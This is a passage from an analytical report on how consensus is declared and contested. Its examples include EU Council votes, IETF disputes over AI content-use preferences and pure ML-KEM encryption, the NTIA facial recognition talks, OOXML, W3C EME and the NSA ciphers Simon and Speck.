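Their method counts every consensus decision as full agreement, because leaving these decisions out makes countries look more divided than they are. This risks overstating agreement, since it assumes there was no hidden dissent. The assumption may be reasonable for comparing countries' foreign policies across thousands of resolutions, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many people opposed a particular decision.

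### The case for real compromise

Many researchers think the Council's unanimity reflects a real effort to accommodate governments that could have been outvoted. Dorothee Heisenberg and others argue that negotiators learn a norm of seeking consensus and pass it on to newcomers. Von Ondarza and Stürzer also conclude that majority voting mainly pushes governments towards compromise. In their data, the Council rarely outvoted four or more countries at once.

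The majority has practical reasons to accommodate a minority. Governments have to put EU laws into effect, and one that lost a vote may do so late or badly. Van Aken adds that the Council bargains with the European Parliament over most laws and is in a stronger position when its members are united. Novak, however, concludes that these negotiations make general agreement harder to reach, because their deadlines leave less time to look for it.

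Governments may also trade votes, with one accepting a law it dislikes in return for support on another. A government that votes yes for this reason doesn't agree with the text, but it hasn't simply been defeated either. Resnick rejects the same kind of horse-trading in the IETF.

Häge argues that governments can reach consensus without a culture of it. Governments want to belong to a group large enough to block a law, so they moderate their positions and join others with similar views. If every government ends up in such a group, no group can be ignored and they all have to compromise.

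The Council's negotiations over a batteries directive in late 2004 show how this can happen. France feared for hundreds of jobs at a battery factory and rejected any ban on cadmium in batteries for cordless power tools, while Sweden and Denmark wanted a complete and immediate ban. The presidency also proposed requiring countries to collect 60 per cent of used batteries after ten years, while Italy, Latvia and the UK wanted 40 per cent.

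Over about four weeks, the 25 governments formed three coalitions, each large enough to block the text. Ministers then agreed to exempt power tools, to hold a review after four years "with a view to" a ban, and to set the collection target at 45 per cent. Belgium and Ireland abstained over cadmium, and Italy and Greece over the target.

France had obtained the exemption, so its support was probably sincere. Sweden and Denmark got only a review, but they may still have thought a partial ban better than none. If the researcher had seen only the final votes, these three governments would have looked equally satisfied.

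Häge tested the explanation with a computer model. Each simulated government starts at a random point on a grid that represents two issues. Governments take turns checking whether their group can block a decision. If it cannot, they join the nearest group, provided it is at least as large as their own. With 25 governments and a threshold of 72 per cent, a law needs 18 supporters, so eight governments can block it.

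A run of the model counts as consensus if every government ends up in a blocking group, and as contested if one group becomes large enough to pass the law alone. In 1,000 runs for each size of Council, the model reached consensus 85 per cent of the time with both 15 and 25 members, compared with actual averages of 82 and 86 per cent. It was less accurate for 12 members, where it reached consensus in 89 per cent of runs, compared with an actual rate of 75 per cent in the only year on record.

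The model's rate of consensus hardly changed with the number of members. This is more impressive than the high rate itself, which Häge had designed the model to produce. Under several other theories, dissent should have risen when ten countries joined in 2004. For example, vote trading is harder in a larger group, and many newcomers arriving at once should weaken an informal norm.

But the model assumes that everyone will vote yes once every group can block, without simulating the final compromise. In the batteries case, four governments still abstained. The model also lets negotiations continue until isolated governments have found a group. Häge argues that coalitions have a reason to wait, since they gain influence as they grow. Novak's interviewees said that the presidency usually stopped as soon as it had enough votes, which would leave isolated governments with nothing.

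### Telling compromise from concealment

Under both accounts, most laws would pass without recorded opposition, so a high rate of unanimity does not show which is correct. The rarity of votes with four or more opponents is also consistent with both, since the Council may have accommodated a large minority or its members may have kept quiet.

A better test would look at what silent opponents received. If they obtained changes on their most important issues even after the presidency had a majority, they were probably part of a real compromise. If the text stopped changing once the presidency had a majority, and governments that preferred the old rules still voted yes, it is more likely that their votes concealed opposition. Researchers would need dated drafts and positions for this, as Häge had for the batteries directive.

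Researchers could also compare countries with similar positions but different pressures at home. If governments that must report their opposition to parliament vote against proposals more often than others that wanted the same thing, some of the others are probably hiding their opposition. Raw totals are not enough to show this. Von Ondarza and Stürzer found that the UK was in the minority 167 times before it left the EU, while France was only five times between 2010 and 2023. French ministers may have got what they wanted more often, or they may have been more careful to conceal their opposition when they did not.

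The evidence so far suggests that unanimity in the Council is a mixture of real compromise and concealed defeat. Novak's interviews strongly suggest that concealment is not rare, and the batteries negotiations that at least some compromise is real, but none of these studies gives the proportions.

### Ministers and standards experts

A convenor who proposes a clause for an AI standard and hears no objection is in much the same position as the Council's presidency. In both cases, a minority may dislike the text but stay silent, partly because its members will need the chair's goodwill later. Novak's evidence is useful because it comes from experienced negotiators, who were not simply too shy or poorly informed to object.

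Ministers' main reason for hiding a defeat, avoiding blame from voters, applies less clearly to standards experts, who have no voters. A company's expert may still prefer not to tell an employer about a lost argument. An expert from a consumer organisation might want the objection in the minutes to show the organisation's members that somebody raised it, much as some ministers vote no to send a signal. Blame avoidance could therefore hide some interests' opposition more than others'.

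Experts in a European working group also have no published individual votes, and outsiders cannot read the minutes of JTC 21. The closest equivalent to the Council's record is the later ballot of national standards bodies, which uses the same two thresholds. But an abstention in that ballot does not help block the standard, so it is weaker evidence of opposition than a government's abstention in the Council. The percentages from Council studies should not be applied to the working group or the ballot.

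The most important difference may be that a working group has no defined blocking minority. Council delegates can calculate whether they have enough allies to block a proposal, bargain while they do, and stop objecting once they have lost. An expert in a working group has to guess how the convenor will judge an objection, and may give up on a change that the group would have accepted if asked.

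## What IETF archives and fieldwork show

Outsiders can use the IETF's public records to check how a chair judged the objections in a particular case. The records are especially full for two recent disputes, one about AI companies' use of published content and the other about encryption.

### Publishers' preferences about AI

Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away from their pages. Publishers have a much harder time allowing one use of a page, such as search, while refusing another, such as training an AI model. In January 2025 the IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) to write a standard vocabulary for such preferences and a method of attaching them to content. The charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, rules out work on enforcement, so a company could read a publisher's preference and disregard it.

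Dividing up the uses was difficult. An AI company may train a model on an article, which changes the model's parameters. It may also have a finished model look up the article while answering a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Publishers worry about RAG because someone who gets the answer from a chatbot has less reason to visit the publisher's site. Nearly all search engines now use AI to find and rank pages, so a publisher who refused every use of AI might disappear from search results.

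Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), an update from the organisation of one of the draft's two editors, reported that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus after a design team meeting in July 2025. But it described positions on one possible category, the use of content by already trained models, as "irreconcilable".

In September the chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, issued a two-week last call. They asked people to say whether they supported the text or objected to it, and to give reasons for any objection. The text, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), had four categories. "Automated Processing" covered everything, including search and AI training, and AI training included generative AI training. No category was specifically for RAG.

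### A last call that failed

Five days into the last call, Eric Rescorla objected that the draft was too closely tied to current technology. A company could train a model on a small part of its document collection and retrieve the rest as needed. It would still be using publishers' work to generate new content, but most of that use would fall outside the training categories. Rescorla wanted categories based on what a system does with the content, such as directing people to it or producing a substitute for it.

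Nottingham (2025) replied within four hours and turned Rescorla's message into eight numbered issues for the group to track. These covered Rescorla's specific criticisms, such as the vague definition of AI, but not the general objection. Nottingham asked whether that objection should have its own issue. It later led the group to reconsider its whole approach.

Needham (2025), writing from the BBC on the last day, complained instead that the draft had no category covering RAG, although publishers had asked for one at a workshop in 2024, before the group existed. Needham also argued that publishers could not realistically refuse search, so a search category loose enough to include AI answers with links would force them to accept those answers too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Needham added, refers to "any subsequent version" of the robots.txt standard, so the group's drafts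 might create legal obligations.

The archived thread has 11 messages, from six participants and Nottingham, though others may have objected elsewhere on the list. That was enough for the chairs to announce, in their slides for a meeting in Zürich soon afterwards, that the last call "has failed" (IETF, *AI Preferences Zürich*, 2025). Had the chairs taken silence as consent, they could have pointed to all the subscribers who had not objected.

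The slides also suggest why the chairs had been confident. After an earlier meeting in Brussels, the group appeared to be converging, and it was "not apparent then how strong the disagreements in the group were". Many new participants had joined since that meeting, so some of the earlier agreement may have reflected who was taking part as well as what people were willing to say. The chairs did have some warning, since Open Future had described the deadlock over trained models less than three weeks before the last call.

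### What left the draft and what came back

The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) compares a preference about AI in general to one about whether programmers may use Python. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) explains how the group moved in Zürich from categories based on how content enters an AI system to categories based on what comes out. The new proposal included "AI Output", which would have covered RAG, but the chairs said the proposal did not have consensus.

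The term "AI Output" was gone by December. According to the minutes of a March 2026 IETF meeting, Nottingham said that people had criticised it since Zürich and that "a lot of the contentious terms" were now out of the vocabulary (IETF, 2026). The chairs were aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product".

| Version | Training | AI systems' use of content in answers | Search | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
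| September 2025 | AI Training, including Generative AI Training | None | Search | Automated Processing |
| October 2025 | Foundation Model Production | AI Output | Search | None |
| December 2025 | Foundation Model Production | None | Search | None |
| August 2026 | AI Model Training | None | Search | None |
| September 2026 | AI Training | AI Use | Search | None |

Removing disputed clauses helps a group agree on the rest, but a removed clause may be the reason some participants joined. The minutes of another meeting that month, the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), record participants calling retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) the central issue and asking why it had stalled. A participant writing for EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation, wondered why the group spent so much time on search while "the more important AI-input term is left aside".

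The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record both sides of the argument over a RAG category. Two participants who favored one cited data suggesting that crawling for RAG was replacing ordinary search traffic, and worried that AI answers could attach a publisher's name to a garbled recipe or a wrong itinerary. Another thought that trying to control how people use information after publication conflicted with the basic bargain of the open web. The two advocates then joined Krishnan and a fourth participant in a small group to draft the category.

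The category returned in September 2026 as "AI Use", a year after Needham's objection. Keller and Thomson (2026) define it as using an asset as input to a generative model when the user has not directly provided the asset. The group has not settled whether a user who pastes in a link has "directly" provided the page. The draft opens with a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS".

A list of acceptable reasons for ignoring a preference also disappeared and has not returned. The 2025 text gave examples such as producing captions for disabled people or preserving historical web pages. Rescorla feared that readers would treat any reason not on the list as less valid, and Needham wanted to leave the matter to policymakers. In April 2026 one participant defended the list because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise doubt that public-interest exceptions still applied.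 Another replied that such exceptions were outside the group's charter. The Keller and Thomson draft of August 2026 states only that it does not consider what might justify ignoring a preference. That wording is easier for everyone to accept, but it does not help cautious libraries and universities.

### Polls that did not settle the text

The group also polled the room several times at the April meeting. One poll showed a "strong preference" for a broad definition of AI training that was not limited to generative models, and the next day the group agreed to remove references to a model's parameters. Five months later, the draft defined training as modifying "the learned parameters of a generative AI model", which reversed both decisions. The draft still reflected a third result, in which 75 per cent of the room wanted to drop the requirement that search excerpts be verbatim.

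The minutes labelled these decisions preliminary and subject to confirmation on the mailing list. This is close to Resnick's recommendation that chairs use a poll as a starting point. Someone who read only the April minutes would be wrong about what the group later wrote. The minutes give percentages but not the number of people, so 75 to 25 could have been 30 against 10 or 6 against 2.

The group's original deadline was the end of August 2025. The area director moved it to August 2026 five days after the failed last call closed, according to the IETF's history of the group, and that date has also passed. By November 2026 Nottingham was asking participants on the IETF's mailing list about another interim meeting in February 2027. A chair who simply counted supporters might have finished a year earlier, possibly with a vocabulary that gave publishers no way to refuse RAG.

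### Following objections into the text

The IETF publishes both the messages and the drafts, so a reader can check what happened to each objection. The table compares Rescorla's and Needham's main points from September 2025 with the draft a year later.

| Objection | Raised by | Draft of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Processing is too broad | Both | Removed |
| The reasons for ignoring preferences should go | Both | Removed |
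| The definition of AI is too vague | Rescorla | Removed |
| Publishers need a category for RAG | Needham | Added as AI Use |
| Search could include AI-written summaries | Needham | Summaries excluded |
| "No preference" should read "unknown" | Needham | Changed |
| The text should not discuss default values | Rescorla | Unchanged |
| Training and retrieval are the same from a site's point of view | Rescorla | Still separate categories |

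Judged by the draft's text, both objectors did well. Rescorla's specific criticisms had more success than the general one, since the draft again separates training from retrieval, a distinction Rescorla thought publishers had no reason to care about. Needham got nearly everything except some editorial changes. The match between their objections and the changes does not prove that either of them caused the changes, because other people made some of the same points. But it is stronger evidence than a declaration of consensus, and nobody could make the same comparison for a European AI standard without its minutes and working drafts.

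### Encryption without a backup

The other dispute concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Before two computers can exchange encrypted data, they have to agree on a secret key. A large enough quantum computer could break the usual elliptic-curve methods, so engineers are adding ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist such a machine. A hybrid uses both, so an attacker has to break both to learn the key. The disputed draft specifies ML-KEM alone.

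Opponents think this is an unnecessary risk. ML-KEM has had less scrutiny than elliptic curves, and if someone finds a serious flaw in it, a hybrid connection is still as secure as an ordinary one is today. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, put the hybrid's overhead at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time.

Supporters say publishing a specification does not mean recommending it. Dukhovni (2026), replying to Lee, pointed out that the document would be informational, not a standard, and that the public registry of TLS options would mark it "RECOMMENDED=N". The document would give people who had already chosen ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. A participant posting as dapon.crypto, who had worked on ML-KEM as a cryptographer at NIST, the US standards agency, also urged the group to publish.

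The two sides could disagree about the draft even if they agreed about the mathematics. The argument that "nobody has to use this" is an answer to the security objection only if publication will not lead many more people to use it. Opponents doubt that, and some accuse the US National Security Agency of pushing the draft to get the IETF's endorsement for weaker encryption.

### The declaration and the appeals

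On 1 April 2025 two chairs of the TLS working group, Sean Turner and Joseph Salowey, asked whether the group should adopt the draft as a basis for its work. The third chair, Deirdre Connolly, stood aside because she had co-written it. Two weeks later Turner announced that there seemed to be consensus. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein immediately objected on the list that several people had raised basic flaws, starting with the lack of an elliptic-curve backup.

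Bernstein asked how the chairs had reached their conclusion, if not by tallying positive votes. An area director answered, in a message in the IETF archive, that there was "clearly consensus based on the 67 responses to the adoption call". Bernstein had also objected that if the IETF accepted this option, it would have no principled way to refuse options chosen by other governments. The director ruled this objection out of scope because the document set no policy for governments.

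An objector cannot learn from the number 67 which arguments the group considered or why it rejected them, and so might well want the written reasoning that Nottingham and Resnick propose.

Bernstein complained to the area directors on 5 June. According to Bernstein (2025), one of them, Paul Wouters, replied a week later and declined to "get to the content of the complaint". Bernstein took the matter to the IESG in August, arguing in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025) that the chairs had erred in both their procedure and their conclusion.

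The IESG responded by requesting an evaluation of the adoption call. The resulting review (IETF, 2025) concluded, as the chairs had, that there was rough consensus to adopt. More than half of the messages it counted came after the chairs announced the result (about 50, compared with about 40 before). The review counted messages rather than people, and neither its count nor the area director's 67 separates supporters from opponents.

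### Three last calls

Adoption only makes a draft the group's working text, and the chairs reached a different conclusion about publishing this one. After a last call that ended on 26 November 2025, they told the group in another message in the IETF archive that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is". A second last call had also drawn opposition by February 2026. Bernstein (2026) later named 22 people who had filed objections to it, including Bernstein.

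The chairs then planned to ask the group specifically about changes to the motivation and security sections. One person who objected to a revised version asked the chairs to treat the objection as blocking, although rough consensus gives no individual a veto.

The third last call was due to close on 8 July 2026. Six days earlier, Lee posted the arguments against the draft to an outside cryptography mailing list and called the procedure a "vote". Another participant thought people were packing the room and admitted to taking part. They said the new draft resolved some objections "but not the fundamental one", and that they had not yet read a plausible answer to Bernstein's points.

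Resnick's example of 100 newcomers against five regulars fits this situation well. A chair who follows it would ignore how many people Lee had recruited and ask whether any of them had brought an argument that the group had not answered. But the group disagreed about whether the fundamental objection had been answered. Supporters could say that the "not recommended" flag answered it, while opponents could say that the flag left the risk in place. Under RFC 7282, the chair judges between them, but Bernstein was contesting the chair's judgement.

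The IESG opened an IETF-wide last call on 30 July 2026, with comments due by 13 August. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), the draft then needed one more IESG decision to be published as an informational document. By that point, objectors had delayed the draft and secured revisions but had not stopped it.

Everyone could see who objected and why, but the dispute still lasted more than a year, because a public record can show that somebody replied to an objection without settling whether the reply was good enough.

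### Who writes the messages

Two famous disputes are too small and unrepresentative a sample to show whose contributions usually shape IETF documents. To find out, someone would have to trace how objections changed the text of hundreds of ordinary drafts. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) measured who writes to the mailing lists, which is easier, by combining the public mail archives with the IETF's records of who held which role.

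Area directors made up less than 1 per cent of active participants, a share that stayed constant. Working group chairs were active on the lists, and area directors were much more so. The study also found signs that communication was becoming less concentrated in the hierarchy. Heavy posting is only weak evidence of influence, though. An area director may send many messages about procedure without changing a sentence of a draft, while one message from Needham listed several changes that later appeared in the AIPREF draft.

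The study could include only people who wrote something. Corinne Cath's fieldwork gives a better idea of why others might not. For *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021), Cath followed human rights advocates working in the IETF from 2017 to 2020, studied its archives and conducted 65 interviews. The thesis examines how the organisation's culture and what Cath calls its exclusionary working practices affected the reception of human rights concerns.

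Cath wrote for Hackcurio that the IETF has a reputation for "loud men talking loudly". In Cath's slides from a 2021 talk, one interviewee describes deciding that "enough is enough", and adds that women get plenty of such treatment in their personal lives without having it at work. Cath argues that the IETF confuses open procedures with an accessible culture. In *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, Cath (2026) maintains that power in the organisation does not operate through formal exclusion.

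In the simple model of objecting, the prospect of a week of hostile replies raises the burden *c*, even for someone with the same rights to post and appeal as everyone else. People who tire of such replies may stop objecting or leave the group.

Cath's fieldwork helps explain how this happens but is weak evidence of how often it does. Human rights advocates were bringing unfamiliar questions to engineers, so they may have met more resistance than, for example, a network operator who disliked a data format. The fieldwork also ended five years before AIPREF began its last call, and Cath did not set out to count how many people withheld a specific objection to a specific draft.

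### People missing from the archive

An open archive is most useful when somebody has objected at least once, because readers can then see whether anyone replied, how long the reply took and whether the text changed. They can also see a chair's mistakes, as they could when AIPREF's apparent convergence collapsed within two weeks.

The archive is less complete for people whose access the IETF limits. The participant who discussed room packing also asked why Bernstein was under moderation, which means that the list's managers check a person's messages before posting them. The participant thought the announcement did not make the reason clear. Moderation may be a fair response to someone's conduct, but it makes the list a less direct record of what that person wanted to say.

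The archive has almost nothing on people who never write. AIPREF's list held 1,589 messages by 6 November 2026, but they don't show how many subscribers read the last call, disliked the draft and assumed that Rescorla or the BBC would deal with it. Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma predicts that some did. The archive would also miss a small publisher who had never heard of the IETF. A researcher could find these people by sending a short private survey to every subscriber before the next last call, including those who have never posted, and by interviewing participants who have unsubscribed.

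## Four earlier disputes over declared consensus

An objector who gets nowhere in a working group can sometimes walk out, appeal or force a vote. Objectors used all three tactics, with differing outcomes, across four disputes outside the IETF. The disputes concerned a US code for facial recognition, an office file format, copy protection for web video and two ciphers designed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Outsiders heard of all four only through people who kept fighting, so the cases can suggest what helps such people, but not how often others give up.

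### The facial recognition talks

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, opened talks on how companies should use facial recognition. The goal, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Meetings Regarding Facial Recognition Technology*, was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". Anyone could take part in the process, which the agency described as "consensus-driven". But its announcement did not define consensus or assign anyone to declare it. The participants would set their own procedures, and if they disagreed, NTIA would help them look for a compromise "rather than substituting its own judgment". The agency suggested freezing a draft for outside review after a meeting in June 2014.

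Privacy groups wanted companies to ask permission. In the first months of the talks, the American Civil Liberties Union submitted *An Ethical Framework for Facial Recognition*. It would have required companies to get informed, written consent before storing anyone's face for recognition, and again before sharing the data or using it for a new purpose. It would also have let people see, correct and delete their data.

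The talks took up easier matters first. Next TV's *Stakeholders Vet Facial Recognition Guidelines* reported that at one meeting, Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy called discussing data retention and security "incredibly premature" because the group had not yet settled what rights consumers had. The main question was still open in June 2015. Broadcasting & Cable's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions* describes an email in which NTIA listed as unresolved whether to exempt fraud and theft prevention, and whether facial recognition should otherwise be allowed by default.

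The privacy groups proposed that companies should need people to opt in, with some exceptions. Industry participants could not agree to that, or to a narrower rule the groups then offered, Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy & Technology explained in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. On 16 June 2015, after 16 months and, by The Intercept's (2015) count, a dozen meetings, the nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout the talks all withdrew.

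The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and one of the nine signatories' organisations, published their joint statement (EFF, 2015). The groups wrote that, at a minimum, people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. They had been unable to get agreement "even with that basic, specific premise".

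NTIA said it was disappointed but would keep holding meetings because a substantial number of participants wanted to continue. Bedoya replied that without consumer groups there was no "multi" in the multistakeholder process. The ISO/IEC definition of consensus would at least have required someone to decide whether the privacy groups were an important part of the concerned interests. The NTIA talks had no such test, and once the groups had left, nobody was there to maintain their objection.

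The last meeting was on 15 June 2016. NTIA's *Agenda* (2016) lists "Discussion of Possible Consensus" as one of its goals and schedules representatives of two industry associations, NetChoice and the International Biometrics Industry Association (IBIA), to present the draft. The agency's record of the talks, NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, states that "a group of stakeholders came to consensus". That is accurate, but a reader who missed the words "a group of" could easily think everyone had agreed.

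### What the groups asked for and what the text gave them

NTIA published the proposals and drafts, so readers can compare the final text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, with the ACLU's framework and a July 2015 draft, NTIA's *Guidelines for the Collection and Use of Facial Recognition*.

| Subject | ACLU framework | Draft of July 2015 | Final text of June 2016 |
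|---|---|---|---|
| Storing a face | Written consent first | No consent rule | Companies "encouraged to consider" whether enrolment is voluntary |
| Sharing the data | Written consent first | "Meaningful control" over sharing with those who would not otherwise have access | Companies encouraged to offer control over sharing with unaffiliated third parties that lack the data |
| Access, correction, deletion | A right to all three | A chance to challenge a decision that bars someone's access | Companies that offer these should explain how they work |
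| Notice | Prominent, whenever the system is in operation | Before or during use, or later if people get choices | Encouraged on premises the company controls |
| Audit trail | Required | None | None |

The groups lost on consent, and on most other points the final text recommends something much weaker than they wanted. It also excludes "security applications", so it does not cover a shop that compares every customer's face with a list of suspected shoplifters. That exclusion settled the question about fraud and theft that NTIA had listed a year earlier. In the street example, even the recommendation to put up a notice would not apply, because a company that names passers-by from a camera on a public street does not control the street.

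Industry proposals are easier to trace in the final text. IBIA (2014) listed factors for companies to consider, including "voluntary or involuntary enrollment" and the risks to the person enrolled, and the final text has much the same list. The day after the walkout, AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) quoted an industry group that thought consensus was possible on "meaningful control" over sharing with anyone who would not otherwise have access. The July draft used nearly the same words, with "should", but by 2016 "encouraged to" had replaced "should" and "meaningful" had been removed.

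The groups left over consent, and the July draft already had no consent rule. If they had stayed, they might have kept the stronger wording and the right to challenge a decision. Their departure made it harder to present the result as a general agreement. In Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, NetChoice's Carl Szabo welcomed "rules of the road" for developers. Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) called the text "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals".

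Four years later, the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Facial Recognition Technology* that NTIA had missed its original goal of a binding agreement among all participants, partly because of the withdrawals. Objectors had more success with state legislatures. Illinois and Texas already required consent, and Washington State passed a similar law in 2017. Illinois's law also lets people sue, and in January 2020 Facebook proposed to pay $550 million to settle a case brought under it.

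Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw from the NTIA*, blamed companies' lack of any incentive to accept limits on their business. Kaminski (2016), in *When the Default Is No Penalty*, made a related argument about NTIA's privacy talks in general. She argued that because little federal privacy law or enforcement backed the talks, companies had little to fear if the talks failed and might even see an agreement as the penalty.

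### Office Open XML

Office Open XML is the file format that Microsoft created for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The industry association Ecma International adopted it and in December 2006 submitted it to JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC, under the fast-track procedure. A fast-track text arrives complete and goes to a ballot of national bodies, so no ISO working group has spent years negotiating its wording.

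The specification ran to more than 6,000 pages, and critics thought it contradicted existing standards. The first ballot closed in September 2007. Only 53 per cent of participating members voted in favour, well short of ISO's two-thirds threshold, and 26 per cent of all votes were against, just enough to block the draft. Those who voted against it, and others, sent 3,500 comments, which ISO (2008) reduced to just over 1,000 by removing duplicates.

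National delegations met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to go through Ecma's 1,027 proposed responses. Eight-hour days would have allowed about two minutes and twenty seconds for each. Alex Brown, who convened the meeting, had warned in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting* (Brown, 2007) that there would be no press, observers or recording, and had added that dissatisfied national bodies could vote against the standard if time ran out.

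The delegates did run out of time. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer and critic of the format who was in Geneva that week, described the result in *Showdown in Geneva* (2008). The delegates discussed and voted on 63 responses individually and adopted another 126 minor corrections. They dealt with the other 838 in a written ballot, in which a delegation could vote on particular responses and choose a default for the rest. Six delegations chose to approve by default, four to disapprove and 18 to abstain, while four refused to register a vote.

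Among participating members alone, the default votes split four to four, so Brown's decision to let every delegation vote mattered. Brown replied to Updegrove that the article contained "surprising inaccuracies" about the ballot and its rules. The heads of ISO and IEC later defended Brown's decision, saying a narrower vote would have disenfranchised delegations in the room.

Microsoft counted 1,014 of the 1,027 responses as resolved, or 98.7 per cent. Brazil's national body counted 81.6 per cent as decided by the default vote, mostly without discussion. The two figures are consistent, because a bulk ballot can resolve a comment even if nobody discussed it.

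The delegates had agreed to the bulk ballot by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions. According to Brazil's appeal, reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), they chose this method only because it was the "less bad" one available. Even a recorded vote can therefore hide dissent when the alternatives are poor enough. Brazil also complained that its objection to splitting the standard into parts appeared in the edited meeting notes but not in the resolutions.

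Delegates at the meeting discussed accessibility, date formats and what a product must do to conform, and they changed and restructured the text. National bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their votes, without a complete revised text to read. Support among participating members rose to 75 per cent, and opposition among all voters fell to 14 per cent.

ISO attributed the switched votes to the changes. South Africa's standards body complained that large multinational companies influenced national bodies and that block voting overrode other countries' legitimate concerns. The vote totals fit either explanation, and national bodies could change their votes for any reason.

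Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Several of them complained that the meeting was too short and that no final text had appeared. South Africa and Venezuela added that they had to analyse far too much information in far too little time. The heads of ISO and IEC replied that this was a matter for national bodies' judgement, "which they expressed through their positive or negative vote". They gave much the same answer to the complaint that the document was not ready, and so used the final ballot to answer complaints about the conditions in which national bodies had cast it.

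The two organisations' management boards had to approve, by a two-thirds majority, any further action on an appeal. Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* reports that between two and four of the IEC board's 15 members wanted each appeal to continue when the board voted on whether to drop it. Brazil, a board member, voted to drop India's appeal because India wanted a different remedy. On 15 August 2008 ISO announced that all four appeals had failed. Updegrove's *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces the statement.

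ISO and IEC published the standard that November. Six ISO members had already questioned the organisation's relevance, according to InternetNews' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008). Sweden, which had not supported the appeals, asked for a review of JTC 1's separate rules, especially the fast track. JTC 1 later moved to the common ISO/IEC Directives with its own supplement.

### Encrypted Media Extensions

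The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages and browsers, defined consensus in its process document as support from a substantial number of participants with no formal objection from anyone. Silence counted as abstention. In 2017 its Director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, could overrule a formal objection.

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) let a web page play copy-protected video through a decryption component in the browser. US law restricts bypassing copy protection, even for some otherwise lawful purposes. Security researchers feared that companies could sue them for examining the component and publishing its flaws. The EFF, by then a W3C member, proposed that other members promise not to use such laws against legitimate work, including security research and adapting video for disabled viewers.

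The consortium did not make that promise a condition of going ahead. Berners-Lee argued that video companies would use copy protection anyway, and that a common browser interface would be safer for users than separate plug-ins or apps. In July 2017 he overruled the objections. The EFF then gathered enough support from other members to force a vote, in the consortium's first such appeal. The members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions.

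W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017. It contained requirements on security and privacy but no protection for researchers, and the EFF resigned the same day. The appeal did not change the text, but it showed that about 31 per cent of those voting were opposed.

In 2023 the consortium transferred decisions on formal objections from the Director to a council drawn from its Advisory Board, its Technical Architecture Group and its chief executive. The council has to explain each decision in a report, and members who disagree can add a minority opinion. The consortium made the change mainly so that it could work without Berners-Lee as Director, rather than in response to the EFF. Even so, future objectors will have written reasons to contest, much as Nottingham and Resnick want in the IETF.

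### Simon and Speck

The NSA published Simon and Speck in 2013 as ciphers for devices with little computing power. The United States then proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, an international standard for such ciphers. National bodies in the responsible JTC 1 subcommittee had to support the proposal at successive stages before the ciphers could be added.

Some of their experts did not trust the NSA, which had designed Simon and Speck. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had strengthened suspicions that the agency had put a backdoor in an earlier random number generator, which ISO had standardised. The original paper on Simon and Speck also left out the designers' security analysis. Delegates from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected, and critics wanted to know how the NSA had chosen the design.

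The NSA supplied more explanation and gave up the weaker versions of the ciphers, but it did not win over enough national bodies. In April 2018, after more than three years of argument, the subcommittee abandoned the proposal. Nobody had published a practical attack on the full versions, but the objectors did not need one, because it was up to the NSA's supporters to persuade others to include the ciphers.

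One subcommittee refused to add the ciphers to ISO/IEC 29192-2, which still includes neither, but later in 2018 another subcommittee of JTC 1 published both as security options for radio-frequency identification tags. Objectors who succeed in one group may have to make their case again in another.

### What helped the objectors

Where there was a defined vote, objectors knew how many votes they needed, but they had to keep their allies until the last ballot. Opponents of Office Open XML had enough votes to block it in September 2007 but no longer had them six months later, after the meeting in Geneva. Critics of Simon and Speck kept their allies through the final ballot. In the NTIA talks, nine organisations agreed with one another about consent, but they could not stop the text because there was no voting rule and they had no ally in industry.

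Technical evidence had the most influence when the proposer had to supply it. National bodies sent thousands of comments on Office Open XML, many of them technical, and most were put to a bulk ballot. The delegates who doubted Simon and Speck had less evidence, but they could reasonably say that the NSA had not supplied enough. Public records were useful mainly afterwards, when anyone could use them to check how little of the ACLU's framework reached the NTIA text. None of the four decisions was reversed because of them.

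Kaminski's point about what happens if talks fail may explain more of the difference than any of these:

| Dispute | If the participants had not agreed | Who could live with that? |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Most companies could carry on without asking consent | Industry |
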